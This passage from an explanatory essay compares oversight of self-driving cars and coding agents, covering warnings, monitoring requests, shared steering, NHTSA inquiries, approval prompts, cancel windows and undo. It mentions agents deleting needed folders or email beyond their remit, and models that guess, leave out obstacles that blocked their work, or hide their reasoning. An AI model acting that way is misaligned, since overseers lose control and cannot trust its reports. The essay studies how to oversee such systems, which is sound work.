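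Helldin and colleagues used seven bars instead of a face. According to *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, drivers who could see the bars looked away from the road for longer to do other tasks, yet took over faster than those who could not. That is a good result as long as the bars drop before every failure. If the system fails with all seven bars lit, a driver who has learned to look away is worse off than one who never had the display.

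Kunze and colleagues tested a still finer scale. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself through fog while they searched for targets on a tablet. Some saw a beating heart on a display, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase. The car issued a single takeover request seven seconds before a collision, and the group with the heartbeat took over more safely. They also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task.

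The workload results seem to conflict, since Seppelt and Lee's display freed attention and the heartbeat display took it up. Much of the difference probably comes from the secondary tasks. Seppelt and Lee's participants answered questions about restaurants, which left their eyes free, while participants in the heartbeat experiment did a visual search, which competes with any new display for the driver's gaze. A driver reading a phone would be closer to the participants in the heartbeat experiment.

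Lights and vibrations can reach a driver who isn't looking at the dashboard. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared a system that gave only sound warnings with one that used lights to direct attention outside the car and shook the seat when the driver needed to intervene. In some situations the lights helped drivers detect hazards, but drivers did not intervene any better. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect the combined signals were too annoying when drivers had to act. The result also fits the Volvo track experiments, in which drivers noticed the obstacle and then waited.

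A display that people like or understand may not affect when they intervene. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos over three days, with graphics showing how certain the car was about what it had detected and what pedestrians would do. They measured perceived safety, trust and mental effort. Participants could not brake because they were watching videos, so a separate test would be needed to measure whether the graphics affect when people intervene.

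### Asking the driver to watch

A car can also prompt the driver to watch the road before it is clear whether the driver will need to take over. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested such monitoring requests with 41 people in a driving simulator and analysed the results of 38. Participants played games on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 kilometres an hour. In one drive, the car said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each pedestrian crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. In another drive, participants received only the takeover request.

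| | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to brake after the takeover request | 1.86 seconds | 2.30 seconds |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 0.38 seconds before the takeover request | 2.64 seconds after it |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Confidence in the system, from 0 to 100 | 84.2 | 75.0 |

Braking 0.44 seconds sooner would save the motorway driver 13 metres. Monitoring requests also caused almost no needless braking, with only one instance in 114 approaches to an empty crossing. But a driver who looks up and sees an empty crossing has no reason to brake, so the figure doesn't show how often people would step in if pedestrians were crossing and the car was about to stop for them.

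In a third drive, Lu and colleagues removed the takeover request. The car still asked participants to monitor at each crossing, but at the last crossing it failed to respond to the pedestrians. Three of the 38 drivers hit them. All three had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. At that speed, hard braking has to begin about 0.9 seconds before impact. Even allowing half a second to reach the pedal, the drivers had more than three seconds to decide.

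The other drivers braked an average of 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, about as late as in the drive without monitoring requests, when most of them had been looking at a game. The monitoring request had got them to watch the road, but many seem to have been waiting for a takeover request, even though Lu and colleagues had told them before the experiment that one would come only if the car detected the event.

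The first signal can therefore lose some of its benefit when the second fails to arrive. In Gold and colleagues' earlier experiment, drivers also had to judge for themselves what to do after a request to monitor, and nearly a third of those with their hands off the wheel did not intervene.

Monitoring requests have one clear advantage over Seppelt and Lee's display. The car can use a map and its own position to issue a request before a crossing, even if its camera misses a pedestrian there.

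### Feeling the system steer

A system can also show what it is doing through the steering wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system both turn the wheel, and the driver feels the system's push. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contrasts this with traded control, in which either the person or the system steers at any one time. Supporters of shared control say that it keeps drivers involved, so they can catch the system's errors.

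On the Volvo track, holding the wheel did not clearly help drivers whose car did all the steering. The 15 drivers who used cruise control and steered themselves all avoided the obstacle. Shared control lies between these arrangements because the driver steers along with the car instead of only supervising it.

It also makes a needless intervention less disruptive. A driver who is unsure can push a little against the system and feel whether it pushes back, instead of taking over completely. In the Tesla crashes described earlier, by contrast, pushing hard enough switched the automatic steering off.

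The force a driver feels in the steering wheel shows what the system is doing now, but gives little notice of what it will do next. If the car is heading straight for an obstacle and hasn't begun to swerve, the wheel feels the same whether or not the system has detected the obstacle. The driver therefore can't use shared control to find out which is true until the point when a system that had detected the obstacle would start to swerve.

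There is little evidence on which arrangement is safer. According to de Winter and colleagues, few experiments have compared them directly. An earlier review by de Winter and Dodou found that shared control improved performance only slightly over ordinary driving. Defenders of shared control reply that it aims to keep the driver ready for a failure, and that an average performance score may not capture this readiness. The three debaters eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

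### Warning the driver about the car's next move

Regulators have begun to ask whether drivers can see what a car is about to do. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system involved in the Texas crash described earlier. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and lists reports of cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Some drivers complained that the system gave no warning of what it was going to do. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had stopped completely before it drove into the junction.

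When an automated car stops for a red light, its driver has good reason to think it has detected the light. If the car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers the first five metres in a little over two seconds. By the time the driver notices and brakes, the front of the car may already be in the path of other traffic. A message that the car was about to move would have been useful while it was still stopped.

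NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December 2025, treats poor warning as part of the alleged defect, along with the traffic violations. The agency is considering whether the system's indications of its intended driving responses are "accurate, conspicuous and sufficiently timely" for a driver to supervise safely and intervene.

For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, listing what the system had perceived, what it planned to do, how it showed that plan to the driver, and when the driver steered or braked. Older crash files show when a driver braked but not what the driver could have known about the car's plan. The timelines would help fill that gap, though they would still not show what the driver expected. NHTSA did not set a minimum warning time in its letter, but it asked Tesla whether an attentive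 driver could have intervened in each case.

NHTSA is separately investigating crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility, and moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, with software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Like the frozen shape in Seppelt and Lee's simulator, the warning depended on the sensors that were failing.

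UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in countries that use the United Nations' vehicle rules, distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. If the car proposes a lane change and waits for confirmation, a driver who is unsure can leave the request unanswered. But if the car will change lanes unless the driver objects, the driver needs to know early enough to check the other lane and stop the manoeuvre.

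### Plans and questions from a coding agent

An agent that presents a plan before it starts gives the programmer as much time as they want to object. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found four kinds of oversight among its 17 developers: working out a plan with the agent, setting limits in advance, watching live, and reviewing finished work. The interviews show that experienced developers find planning worth their time, and users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single actions. Neither finding shows how much harm the plans prevented.

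An agent can describe its plan honestly and still leave out the harmful step, because it may not have chosen that step yet. The agent with the full disk might propose to clear out old results before it has opened the folder of measurements, then decide to delete that folder ten minutes later, after the programmer has approved the plan. A useful plan would therefore include limits, such as "delete nothing outside the temporary folder", and require the agent to get approval before exceeding them.

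An agent can ask clarifying questions at this later point. If it stops to ask whether anyone still needs the measurements, the programmer has no deadline and knows exactly what to check. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study rated an agent that asked for help more highly, though that doesn't show that its questions prevented mistakes. An agent can ask only about doubts it recognises, so questions help least with the mistakes it makes confidently.

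An AI that expresses doubt in words may help its overseer even if it doesn't ask a question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it used uncertain language. It also cites Schuff and colleagues, who warn that people can misread a system's explanations because of their own biases and superficial features of the text.

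### Labels, delays and undo

A label can make a dangerous command stand out from dozens of routine ones. If one action in 125 is irreversible, as in the sample of tool calls described earlier, a programmer could read that one carefully and let most of the others pass. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers varied only the text of the command, so it didn't measure how many more people would have refused if a label had marked the action as irreversible.

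Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances. A deleted folder is easy to restore if last night's backup contains it, but not if the folder held the only copy of its files. A label based on the command alone would mark both deletions the same way. A label that also took the backup into account would be more informative, but a mistake would be more dangerous because the programmer might skip reviewing any command without a label.

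Delayed execution lets the programmer object to an action without having to approve every one. The agent announces a deletion, waits for a fixed time, and goes ahead unless somebody cancels. This is one of the steps on Sheridan's scale. Some email programs work the same way, holding a message for a few seconds after the user presses "Send".

The right delay depends on how often the programmer looks at the screen. Suppose the programmer looks every five minutes and needs five seconds to read the command and cancel it. With a 30-second delay, the programmer has to look within the first 25 seconds, which will happen about one time in 12. To catch every deletion, the delay would have to be slightly longer than five minutes. A notification could make a shorter delay sufficient, but only if the programmer can also cancel from wherever they receive it. Summer Yue saw on her phone that her agent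 was deleting email and still had to run to her computer to stop it.

An approval prompt is safer for an action that would do severe harm, because the agent won't act if the programmer is away. A cancel window is better for actions that are usually fine, when waiting for an answer would hold up the work. None of the agent experiments described earlier measured how often people cancel in time.

When an action can be undone, the last effective moment to intervene comes after the action. The programmer can judge the result, which is usually easier than predicting what the agent will do. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the programmer has 30 days to notice that the measurements are missing.

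In the full-disk case, however, moving the folder to the bin on the same disk would free no space, so the agent would have to copy it to another disk before deleting it. Thirty days may also be too short if nobody needs the measurements until the end of the year. The agent must have no access to the undo system, since an agent looking for space could decide that the backups are old results too. None of the agent experiments tested how well people use undo, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss mistakes in finished code, which they therefore wouldn't know to undo.

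### When the agent's account is wrong

Plans, questions and expressions of confidence all depend on the agent describing itself accurately. The description may be incomplete, or it may be mistaken, as when the agent wrongly believes that a folder holds temporary files. The agent may also give a reasonable explanation for an action it chose for another reason, and that explanation is a poor guide to what it will do next.

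Findings from 2026 make this a serious objection. Leading models still often guess when they don't know the answer, and the rate varies widely between models, so an overseer can't assume that "I'm sure" is as reliable from a new agent as it was from an earlier one. In some tests, newer models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked part of their work. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, so an overseer who reads what they did write may see nothing alarming because the important part is missing.

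An alarming statement of intent is still a reason to pause. If an agent announces a plan to delete the measurements, the programmer has a good reason to stop it, even if the agent's explanation is wrong. But a harmless statement doesn't show that the action will be harmless, so it should reassure the overseer only as much as the agent's record justifies.

People find that hard to apply. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of one display suggests that a clear, well-organised account can make an overseer more confident without making them more accurate.

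### Showing the command itself

The overseer can instead look at what the agent has asked the computer to do. The program that carries out a coding agent's tool calls can display the exact command before running it, so the programmer doesn't have to rely on the model's description. If the agent says it will clear out old results but the queued command deletes the measurements folder, the programmer can see the mismatch. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code similarly, giving it the agent's tool calls but withholding the explanations.

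The same applies to a car. A line on the dashboard showing the path the software has sent to the steering is better evidence of what the car will do than a picture drawn by a separate program.

Without a delay, the program may run a queued command milliseconds after displaying it, before a person can read it. The display needs an approval prompt or a cancel window to be useful to a human overseer.

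An exact command can also be hard to interpret. If the agent writes a cleaning program and asks to run it, the queued command may contain only the program's name, and the programmer would have to open the file to discover that it deletes measurements. A trial run that lists the files the command would remove, without removing them, is much easier to judge.

Even a command that the programmer understands may not have the expected effect. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been ordered to close, not whether it had closed. Similarly, a queued command to copy the measurements to another disk doesn't prove that the copy is complete. The programmer needs to check the copy before letting the agent delete the original.

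Accuracy doesn't solve the problem of attention either. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was right in front of them.

### Signals people stop noticing

People learn to ignore a signal that rarely requires action. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tijerina and colleagues in which drivers responded less after frequent notices of uncertainty that required no action. The participants in Lu and colleagues' own study didn't drive long enough for this to happen. Their main drive with monitoring requests lasted about 14 minutes, and two of the five requests were followed by a real takeover request. In ordinary commuting, a driver might pass hundreds of crossings before one led to a takeover request.

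Better automation makes a warning less informative unless the warning improves too. Suppose a system mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and it warns the driver before every failure but also before 5% of the hazards it handles correctly. For every 1,000 hazards, the driver gets about 51 warnings, only one of which precedes a failure. If engineers cut failures to one in 10,000 without improving the warning, the driver is safer but gets about 500 needless warnings for each real one, and so has much less reason to look up when warned.

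Setting a higher threshold for warnings reduces fatigue, but more failures then occur without a warning. This is dangerous when people rely on the warnings. The drivers who hit the pedestrians in Lu and colleagues' experiment had learned to wait for a signal that had always come before. A system could use a mild signal for a small chance of failure and a strong one for a likely failure, as some industrial alarms do. But a driver who learns to ignore the mild signal will again wait for the strong one.

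With coding agents, part of the solution is to decide more in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that stopping an agent to check each action defeats the purpose of using one, while looking only at overall patterns can miss harm until it has happened. They propose that the user set rules and values beforehand, including when the agent must hand a decision back, then review what happened and revise the rules. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, where dozens of small decisions an hour may each look harmless but together damage working relationships or reveal confidential work. A display of the next command would not reveal this kind of harm.

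Their argument is philosophical, and it depends on the user foreseeing what to write down. Who applies the rules also matters. "Ask me if you are unsure" relies on the agent's judgment of its own uncertainty, which has the weaknesses described above, but "Ask me before deleting anything outside the temporary folder" can be enforced by the program that runs the commands. The programmer with the full disk would then get a prompt about the measurements even if the agent was confident.
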